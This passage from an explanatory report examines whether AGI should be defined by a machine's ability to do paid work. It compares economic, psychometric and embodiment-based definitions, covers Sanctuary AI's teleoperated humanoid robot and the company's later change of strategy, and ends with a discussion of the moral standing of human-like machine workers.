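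Aguilera Briones wants to keep economic measures, which track something society cares about and may be the right choice for predicting what will happen to jobs. The mistake is presenting them as direct measures of cognition without an argument connecting the two. The functional reply is such an argument, but it depends on how machines do the work, so it could be right about some machines and wrong about others.

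### Whether the definition reduces people to their output

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, worries more about what the definition implies about people. In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, she argues that OpenAI's wording reduces human intelligence to whatever markets will pay for. On that view, a machine counts as superhuman if it produces valuable output faster and better than people do, even if it feels nothing, cares about no one and doesn't understand why the work matters.

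Marriage counsellor is one of the jobs on Nilsson's list. A machine might give advice that couples rate as highly as a counsellor's, and it would then pass a work-based test for that job. But some couples want another person to listen to them, ideally one who knows what a bad marriage is like. Researchers who took the AI Impacts surveys were told to ignore this kind of work, which matters most to Vallor.

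One reply is that a test doesn't have to describe everything about what it measures. A doctor can use a thermometer to help detect an infection without implying that temperature is all there is to a patient. Nilsson never said that people's worth depends on their jobs, and people at a company could use his test and still believe that the most important parts of life have nothing to do with work.

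That seems a good defence of the test but a weaker defence of the language used to describe it. If OpenAI called its goal "systems that automate most paid work", Vallor would have much less to object to and less reason to read it as a claim about intelligence. Terms such as "human-level" and "superhuman" invite people to compare themselves as a whole with the machine, when the test compares only the output of each.

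In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) add that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever is trying to build it. This is a reason to examine a company's definition carefully, but it can't show that the definition is wrong. Aguilera Briones makes the same distinction, comparing an AI company's definition to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Even if the standard were technically excellent, people would still want someone else to check it.

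In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), a history of AI, the Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues that designers of intelligent machines have imitated the way people organise labour more than the way brains work. His account suggests that AI's connection with work is much older than OpenAI, and that measuring machines by jobs isn't a recent corruption of a purer science.

One of his main examples begins in France in the 1790s, when the engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms. He divided the job among three groups. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple steps, and a third group of several dozen people did the resulting additions and subtractions. Charles Babbage, the English inventor, later designed his Difference Engine to do the third group's work.

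This history helps explain why a work-based definition came so naturally to AI researchers, but it doesn't show that the definition is right. It also gives critics an example. Babbage reported that nine-tenths of the third group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that these workers usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. They did a valuable job well, but most of the intelligence that made the tables possible was in how de Prony and the mathematicians had divided up the work.

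O\*NET divides today's jobs into tasks in a similar way. A machine that does one of those tasks may benefit from the intelligence of whoever separated the task from the rest of the job, wrote the instructions and collected the files. This is less of a problem when a machine does a whole job, because it has to decide what the tasks are.

### Definitions that measure abilities instead

Researchers have proposed several definitions meant to measure intelligence more directly. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare these with companies' definitions and find that the researchers' definitions repeatedly emphasise adaptation, learning and transfer, and give less importance to automating a narrow range of valuable tasks.

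Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, replaces a single threshold with two scales, one for how broad a system's abilities are and one for how well it performs compared with skilled adults.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
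| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Rating performance separately from generality avoids a common confusion. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but not very good, as Agüera y Arcas points out. A system can therefore reach a high level on one task without being AGI. Autonomy is also a separate question, whereas the Charter definition requires it.

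Morris and colleagues classified the leading language models of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead reports that they placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI. The difference probably arises because Morris and colleagues found competent performance on some tasks, such as writing short essays, but only emerging performance on most. They described a suitable set of tests but did not build one. GPT-6 Astra has presumably risen above the 2023 models' level, but there is no official scale for determining its new level.

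A later, more specific DeepMind framework, by Burnell and colleagues, divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling your own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats at each faculty.

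A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each one. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone. This standard specifies which humans the machine has to beat, which the Charter leaves open. Adults without specialist training are much easier to match than the professionals in GDPval, though the machine has to do well on all ten.

The main weakness is that much of the list still lacks good tests. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and their example profiles describe three hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests. The researchers think even a complete profile wouldn't replace testing a machine on the job, because people deciding whether to use a system need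 to know how it does the actual work.

AI systems have already been scored against the psychometric definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarises more than a century of research on human intelligence tests and underlies most modern tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

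| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

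Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition is of human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". They compare the machine with one educated person, who would score about 100% on their measure but only a few percent on the employment test. They also leave out specialist job skills and physical abilities, and say their score doesn't directly predict automation.

GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories shows why the weighting matters. A paralegal who forgot every client overnight would be very difficult to employ, however good her mathematics. Adding up the scores lets strength in one ability make up for a complete absence of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes other ways of averaging that penalise such gaps. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*,

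AGI(p) = (average of x(i)^p)^(1/p)

where x(i) is the machine's score on ability *i*, from 0 to 1. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. At *p* = 0.5 GPT-5 falls to 49%, and as *p* approaches zero its score falls to zero too, because one ability is completely missing. A machine that scored 57% on every ability would stay at 57% throughout. S is also an average of this ordinary kind, so it has the same weakness.

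The rival definitions currently give results that are hard to combine.

| Definition | What it measures | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Breadth, and performance against skilled adults | "Emerging AGI" for language models of 2023 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, against adults with secondary education | Hypothetical systems only |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities, against a well-educated adult | 57% for GPT-5 |
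| ARC Prize | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra |

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they beat educated adults at many mental tasks. The claim could hold if AGI is defined by performance on selected tasks, but it failed under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and the result under the economic definition was unclear. The skill-acquisition result has changed the most since then. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition solved 24% of the private problems in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of visual puzzles, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on that test in November 2026, though under different conditions. The psychometric result is probably out of date too, since GPT-5 was more than a year old by then.

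The objection to measuring work also applies in part to measuring abilities. A few hours of puzzles on an intelligence test can predict how someone will do at much else because people's abilities tend to go together. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and nothing for storing memories, a combination that hardly any human test-taker would show. Aguilera Briones points out that a century of testing people doesn't establish whether the same items measure the same thing in a machine. Like a high score on GDPval, a high psychometric score might mislead because the tested skill normally comes with others in people but may not in machines.

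## Whether paid work leads to human-like minds

People who have the skills for a job also have many other abilities, such as remembering faces and guessing what a colleague is thinking. Some researchers argue that building a machine able to do all our jobs will likewise require building something like a human mind. This is a stronger claim than that such a machine would be intelligent, because a machine could be intelligent and still think very differently from us.

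### One system that people can teach

In the same 2005 article, Nilsson proposed passing the employment test with a single "educable" system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than with a separate program for each job. The system would start with some built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning, and people would teach it the rest.

In his 2008 lecture, Nilsson listed three versions of the idea. Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers imitate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to write an adult's mind from scratch. Nicholas Cassimatis, a cognitive scientist, proposed a "cognitive substrate", a small set of basic mechanisms that could support many other abilities. In Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, staff wrote down common-sense facts by hand, hoping that the program would eventually have enough of them to learn more by itself.

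The lecture also included a joke graph, credited to Peter Hart, of the "age" AI had reached. On the graph, AI had matched a 40-year-old diagnostician around 1970 and a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, and nobody knew when it would match a 10-year-old. The joke reflects a real difficulty for Nilsson's plan. An educable system has to start with what every child knows, which programmers had found harder to write down than a specialist's knowledge.

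Today's language-model agents come much closer to Nilsson's plan than anything available in 2008. A law firm can give the same agent written instructions for checking a lease and then for preparing invoices, without commissioning a new program. But these agents learned mainly by predicting text, which isn't how children learn, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. People can therefore teach a machine a good deal even if it doesn't learn as they do. Nilsson's plan requires a machine that learns well from teaching, but it doesn't specify how the machine's mind should work.

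### Sanctuary AI's premise

Sanctuary AI, the Vancouver robotics company that Gildert and Rose helped found in 2018, made the fullest attempt to connect paid work with a human-like mind. The company's premise was that a machine that can do anything people pay for must have many properties of our minds. Gildert and Rose's incentive argument depends on this premise.

In Sanctuary AI's essay on its suppliers, Rose said the company had to build both a robot that moves like a person and a control system with "most of the properties of the human mind". In about 2009 he told the investor Peter Thiel that somebody would build human-level AI by 2030, and in 2023 he still thought so, "somewhat hesitantly".

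The argument for the premise starts with Rose's claim that more than 98% of all work requires fine manipulation, so a machine that does our work needs hands like ours and a system that can control them. Following Nilsson and other early AI researchers, he held that such a system has to think about the world in symbols. Human minds use a particular set of symbols, and he concluded that robots with human-like minds should use the same set.

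To supply them, the company took a stake in Lenat's firm, Cycorp, and an exclusive licence to use Cyc in humanoid robots. Cyc contained tens of millions of hand-written rules about things people usually take for granted. Rose doubted that larger language models would ever acquire common sense, because so much of it never gets written down.

The 98% figure is hard to accept as a measure of what machines need, because it can only be that high if it includes typing, and a language model can write a contract without typing. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, which suggests how much work might not need robot hands.

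The inference from using symbols to using human symbols is also weak. A robot has to understand the word "fragile" when a manager says it, but it could represent the box and the risk of dropping it in some other way.

### The g+ score

Gildert and Rose wanted to measure how far their robot had come. Their 2023 paper introduced a score called g+, whose name echoes *g*, the psychologists' symbol for general intelligence. It uses 120 of O\*NET's ratings, each of which describes, on a scale from 0 to 7, the level of a skill, ability or area of knowledge that an occupation requires. The score is

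g+ = (100 / 267.3) × Σ r(i)

where r(i) is rating *i*. The ratings of the average occupation add up to 267.3, so the average occupation scores 100. An occupation with the maximum rating on everything would score 314.

| Occupation | g+ | Sum of the 120 ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 100.9 | 269.7 | 2.2 |
| Average occupation | 100 | 267.3 | 2.2 |
| Programmers | 91.7 | 245.1 | 2.0 |
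| Models | 44.7 | 119.5 | 1.0 |

Mathematicians score almost exactly average on this measure, probably because their job requires hardly any strength, balance or night vision, all of which O\*NET rates. A warehouse job that needs a moderate amount of nearly everything can score as high as a job that needs a few rare talents. The score also describes what a job requires rather than what the people in it can do, so a fashion model who is excellent at mathematics doesn't raise the score for modeling.

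The sum is more misleading when the worker is a machine. Of the 120 ratings, 33 are for areas of knowledge, from construction to theology. Suppose a machine got full marks in all 33 and in five of the skills, and zero in everything else. Its ratings would add up to 266 and its g+ would be 99.5, higher than a programmer's. But it couldn't pick up a cup, and it would probably fail at every job on Nilsson's list, because each needs at least a little of many abilities. Comparing its ratings with an occupation's one by one would make these gaps obvious.

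A deeper problem is that g+, like any sum of job requirements, cannot confirm the company's premise that a machine with the range of abilities jobs require would also have a human-like mind. The score could show that a machine had those abilities, but a robot that reached every rating by methods completely unlike human thought would get the same score as one that thought like a person.

### The shop trial

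In March 2023, Sanctuary AI put its robot to work for a week at Mark's, a clothing shop in Langley, British Columbia. The robot, which had no legs, correctly completed 110 tasks. The tasks included picking, packing, cleaning, tagging, labelling and folding, according to New Atlas.

A person was remotely controlling the robot in the shop, according to Eponymous Pickle's *Sanctuary Humanoid Robot* (2023), which reposts an article by the technology journalist Evan Ackerman. In Sanctuary AI's system, the operator wears equipment that passes on what the robot senses, including touch through the gloves, and turns the operator's movements into the robot's.

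The operator therefore did the seeing, understanding and deciding. The trial is good evidence that the robot's body could handle ordinary shop work, but almost no evidence about its mind. If testers had used the trial to rate the robot on O\*NET's scales, they would have credited the machine with the operator's judgement.

Sanctuary AI acknowledged in *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* that people were operating the robots in most of its demonstration videos, though it said the robots could also work by themselves. The company used operators because their movements gave the control software examples to learn from. This is a version of Nilsson's plan, with the operator as the teacher. To find out whether the software can do the job, a tester has to run it without the operator.

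### What became of the company

Gildert left Sanctuary AI in April 2024, and the board removed Rose that November, according to *Sanctuary AI’s board pushed out CEO Geordie Rose* (Look, 2024). The company laid off about 30 people the following week. It had raised 140 million Canadian dollars, which some investors worried was too little. Figure AI, an American competitor, had raised 675 million US dollars in a single round that year.

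In June 2026, Sanctuary AI appointed Daniel Friedmann chief executive. BetaKit's *Robotics startup Sanctuary AI appoints former MDA exec as CEO* reports that the company's "new strategy" is to scale up the technology it already has. Sanctuary now sells software for existing industrial robots instead of waiting for humanoid ones to become common. Thomas (2026), in *Sanctuary AI Evolves Model to Offer Software for Other Robotics Platforms*, describes a test for a car-parts supplier in which a robot plugged a flexible wire into a moving target on a conveyor. The robot took 2.5 seconds per wire and succeeded 99.5% of the time.

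Flexible wires are hard for robots to handle, so this is a technical achievement, but it is only one task. Humanoid.guide's *Sanctuary AI deploys its Physical AI on industrial robots* points out that the test was a proof of concept, with no walking, navigation or whole-body coordination, and that the company hasn't published results from longer runs.

In 2023, Sanctuary AI's *How to Create a General-Purpose Robot* listed human-like intelligence, form and senses as the three essentials, and the company promised to avoid "the special-purpose trap". In 2026 Sanctuary AI described itself more narrowly. It offered to help industrial leaders automate complex tasks and didn't mention human-like intelligence, though it still hoped to supply humanoid robots eventually.

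Sanctuary AI's change of plan is evidence against the idea that the market will pay for a human-like mind, because the customers it found wanted somebody to plug in wires. One company's change of plan can't refute a claim about minds, though, and Sanctuary AI may have had too little money or started too early. Other robot makers have had a similar experience with customers. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* finds that the jobs robots now do commercially, such as warehouse picking and delivery, are simpler ones where purpose-built systems already work well.

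The founders have since gone in different directions. Rose lost his enthusiasm for humanoid robots once they became popular, according to *Former Sanctuary AI CEO Geordie Rose is taking a walk, literally* (Look, 2025). He began working on AI agents that use quantum computers and might be so much better than people at some things that "we could never even understand what it was doing or why". This goal is very different from building a human-like mind. Gildert founded Nirvanic, which aims to use quantum computing to give AI qualities such as intuition and empathy, according to The Quantum Insider's *Vancouver-based Quantum-AI Startup Nirvanic Consciousness Technologies Emerges From Stealth*.

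### Why scales made for people mislead

O\*NET's ratings compare jobs that people do, so they can leave out anything that nearly all people share. Davis warns in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* that this makes the ratings unreliable for machines. A person who does well on a test can probably do what the test was meant to measure, because they also have common sense, working eyes and some idea of what they don't know. A machine may get the same mark without any of these.

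Muehlhauser used the driving test as an example of a vocational exam, but examiners don't check whether a candidate can tell a truck from a billboard, because every human candidate can. Davis cites a fatal crash in which a self-driving car mistook a truck for a billboard above the road. A machine prone to this mistake could still pass the exam, unless a truck happened to trigger the mistake during the test.

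The order of tasks from easy to hard also differs between people and machines. For people, recognising a picture is much easier than drawing one, but for computers the reverse was often true. Davis describes a program that could choose superb moves in Go on the standard 19 by 19 board but couldn't play at all on a 20 by 20 board, where a human beginner might not even notice the change. A rating of 6 out of 7 implies that a person can also do what earns a 3, but it may not imply this for a machine.

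Several of Davis's examples are now out of date. He wrote when GPT-3 was the leading language model, and doubted that a program able to answer a school question about melting iron could say whether you can fold a watermelon. Current models can answer both. His general warning is less dated, as GPT-5's uneven psychometric scores illustrate.

His point about rare errors has become more important. If a machine makes a certain mistake once in a thousand tasks, there is a 90% chance that a test of 100 tasks won't reveal it. An employer who then has the machine do 1,440 tasks an hour should expect the mistake more than once an hour. People make rare mistakes too, but their colleagues can usually guess what kind to look out for.

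Dorsey, writing in the same OECD volume, is more willing to use O\*NET. He proposes that panels of computer scientists, workplace psychologists and people who do the job judge whether AI can perform a given activity. He also notes that descriptions of ability change their meaning as they become more specific. "Manual dexterity" could mean many things, but a panel can watch a robot fold shirts and agree on whether it did it properly.

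This suggests rating machines on specific activities rather than broad abilities. That answers part of Davis's objection, but a panel that watches a robot fold 50 shirts still has to guess what it would do with a coat. Davis doesn't conclude that machines with these weaknesses are useless. An employer can give them only the inputs they handle well and have someone catch the bizarre errors.

### Wheels and legs

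Chess has already provided a small test of Sanctuary AI's premise. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had high hopes for a chess machine in 1958, but in "Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity" they also considered how those hopes might turn out to be wrong. Somebody might find a trick that was to human thought what the wheel is to the leg. It would work very well and perhaps be simple, but it would tell us little about how people think. They saw no sign of such a trick.

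In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. A grandmaster considers very few moves and relies on experience to pick them. Deep Blue's programmers used advice from strong players, but few people would call the result a human-like mind. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, observe that superhuman chess programs can only play chess, and that small changes to the rules can disrupt their play.

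A defender of the premise can accept all of this, because chess is one task and the premise is about a machine that can do *any* paid work. Wheels work better than legs on a road, but a machine that had to go everywhere people go, including up ladders, might well need legs. Similarly, shortcuts might work for each job separately, but doing all of them might require something like a human mind.

When people adopted the wheel, they built roads to suit it. Companies can similarly rearrange work to suit machines, as they do when they lay out a warehouse for robots or use a conveyor to bring each wire to a robot. The more an employer can change about a job, the less the machine has to resemble the person who used to do it. A paralegal's work may change a great deal once courts accept filings directly from software. Jobs in other people's homes are harder to rearrange. A home health aide, for example,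 has to cope with whatever stairs, pets and furniture the patient has.

The premise that paid work leads to human-like minds is most plausible for work that has to be done the way people do it. The Charter definition requires a machine to do only *most* economically valuable work, so developers can skip the jobs most likely to require a human-like mind. Nilsson's original wording doesn't allow this, because it covers all the jobs people ordinarily do.

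### Agents that learned from human writing

Language models are harder to classify than Deep Blue. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they use our concepts and can explain a decision in terms we understand. The same model can discuss a chess game, a lease and a divorce. This training has also given them much of the common sense that Rose thought had to come from hand-written rules.

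AI models still combine abilities in ways that people don't. GPT-5 works far faster than human professionals, and its maker can run thousands of copies at once. Yet GPT-6 Astra did much worse at learning new games when it could rely only on its own notes. A person who was good at learning games would normally remember what they had just worked out.

AI agents also fail in different ways from people. In the Remote Labor Index, one agent delivered a video that was supposed to run 8 minutes but stopped after 8 seconds. A freelancer might deliver a dull or late video, but anyone able to make an 8-minute video would notice that mistake.

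This does not prove that machines doing *all* paid work would remain so different from human minds. Newer models remember more and learn faster, which makes them more like us in some respects. A machine that replaced a paralegal for ten years would need a lasting memory, some ability to plan, and an understanding of what clients want. Human minds have all three, and a modest version of the premise, that any general worker needs functions like these, is very plausible.

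Sanctuary AI needed a stronger version of the claim, that doing human work requires thinking as humans do. A person and an AI system can perform the same function in different ways, such as when the person recalls a client's name from memory and the system finds it by searching a file. The progress of language models so far is better evidence that they share functions with human minds than that they think in similar ways.

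Robot makers also seem to be choosing the cheaper option of reusing existing AI models. Epoch AI expects ready-made language and vision models to do more of robots' thinking, such as working out what somebody wants and where an object belongs. Figure AI has connected OpenAI's models to its robots, and Elon Musk has said Grok will coordinate Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. These companies are using models that others developed mainly for text as the minds of robots with human-like bodies.

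### Why it helps for a worker to be human-like

There is still a practical case for human likeness, because people built most workplaces for themselves. Door handles, ladders and screwdrivers suit human hands. A robot that can use them can work in an ordinary shop, then move to a hotel, without either owner having to rebuild the workplace. Agents that can use ordinary office software have the same advantage.

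Colleagues give vague instructions and expect others to fill in the gaps. "Put those somewhere safe" means something different for medicines than for Christmas decorations. A machine needs a good model of human concerns to understand the difference, though it doesn't need to share those concerns.

Familiar mistakes are also easier to manage. An accountant's office has a second person check the totals because people get tired and transpose digits, but it may have no procedure for catching a worker who adds perfectly and invents an invoice. A machine that failed in the ways people do would not need new checks. This is a good reason to prefer a somewhat human-like worker, even if a less human-like one makes fewer mistakes overall.

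Some researchers have gone further and argued that making machines human-like is the best way to achieve general intelligence. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) at MIT took people as their model because people were the only systems that everyone accepted as intelligent. They built a humanoid robot around four themes: development, social interaction, having a body, and combining different senses and skills.

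Tan and Jaiswal focus on the body. They argue that a machine can't plan a route unless it knows what is feasible for its height and weight, and that a description in words always leaves something out. Anyone who says that a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately relies on people having eaten similar bananas. They also predict that most careful AI researchers won't accept that a machine has general intelligence until it has successfully controlled a robot in the real world for a long time.

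The prediction may be correct, but it is about what would persuade researchers, and it doesn't show that a machine without a body lacks general intelligence. The argument about feasible routes is better, but it doesn't show that the body must be human, since a delivery drone also has to account for its own size and weight and looks nothing like a person.

Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to intelligence* argues that understanding depends on the mental machinery for controlling a body, which also lets us imagine and predict. The body itself is not essential, since a person with paraplegia still understands what words mean. The essay accepts that engineers could build this machinery without a humanoid robot, but gives reasons to use one. That is a sensible position for a researcher choosing a method, but it no longer supports the claim that paid work *requires* a human-like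 mind, only that copying people may be a convenient way to build a worker.

### When the worker may have moral standing

If Sanctuary AI's premise were true, success would create an ethical problem for the seller. A machine with most of the properties of a human mind might have wants of its own, and its interests might then matter morally.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015) that some possible AIs would deserve as much moral consideration as people. Their argument is that if one being deserves less consideration than another, some relevant difference between them has to explain why, and there could be AIs that don't differ from people in any relevant way. They don't think being made of different materials or having a designer is a relevant difference. They add that people who create such a being would owe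 it more than they owe a stranger, much as parents have special duties to their children.

The argument leaves open which machines have moral standing. A good memory and skilful hands probably aren't enough. Many philosophers think that the capacity to suffer matters most, and a machine might do every job in a warehouse without it. The modest version of the premise, on which machine workers share only some functions with us, therefore doesn't imply that they have moral standing. Stronger versions, on which work requires a mind more like ours, make it harder to treat these workers as equipment.

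Rose accepted this consequence. McMaster Daily News' *Solving the world's problems with the help of human-like robots* reports that he described "synths", synthetic humans with the same emotional range and sense of self as people. He thought they should have the same rights as humans and hoped to see them live and work alongside people in Vancouver. Yet a partner of his company described its business as "labor as a service".

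These two plans conflict, because much of the economic incentive to build a human-like worker depends on not treating it as we treat human workers. Suppose a robot costs $8 an hour to run and replaces a shop assistant who earns $20. The shop saves $12 an hour. If the robot has the same rights as the assistant, it is entitled to refuse the work or resign, and perhaps to earn $20 an hour as well, which would raise the shop's cost to $28 an hour.

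A developer might try to avoid the conflict by designing machines that enjoy serving people. Schwitzgebel and Garza object to this in a later essay, "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020). They argue that if a machine has the moral standing of a person, its designers should give it self-respect and the freedom to question the values they gave it. A cheerful servant that can't imagine refusing is disturbing. Its happiness counts for something, since nobody is frustrating its wishes, but its maker chose those wishes to sell its labour.

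Gildert is still interested in this part of the project. The University of Arizona's *TSC Speaker 2026* describes her as passionate about conscious robots as "a new form of symbiotic, friendly life". Nirvanic considers today's AI systems unconscious. If that is right, nobody is wronging the agents that now draft contracts and write code. But there is no agreed test for consciousness, and an agent that learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

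Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that developers avoid building machines whose moral standing is unclear. This may be hard to follow because the change from a simple tool to a person could be gradual. A company that adds memory, then social understanding, then lasting goals, because each lets its machine do more paid work, may have no obvious point at which to stop. It would also have a financial reason to keep calling the machine a tool.
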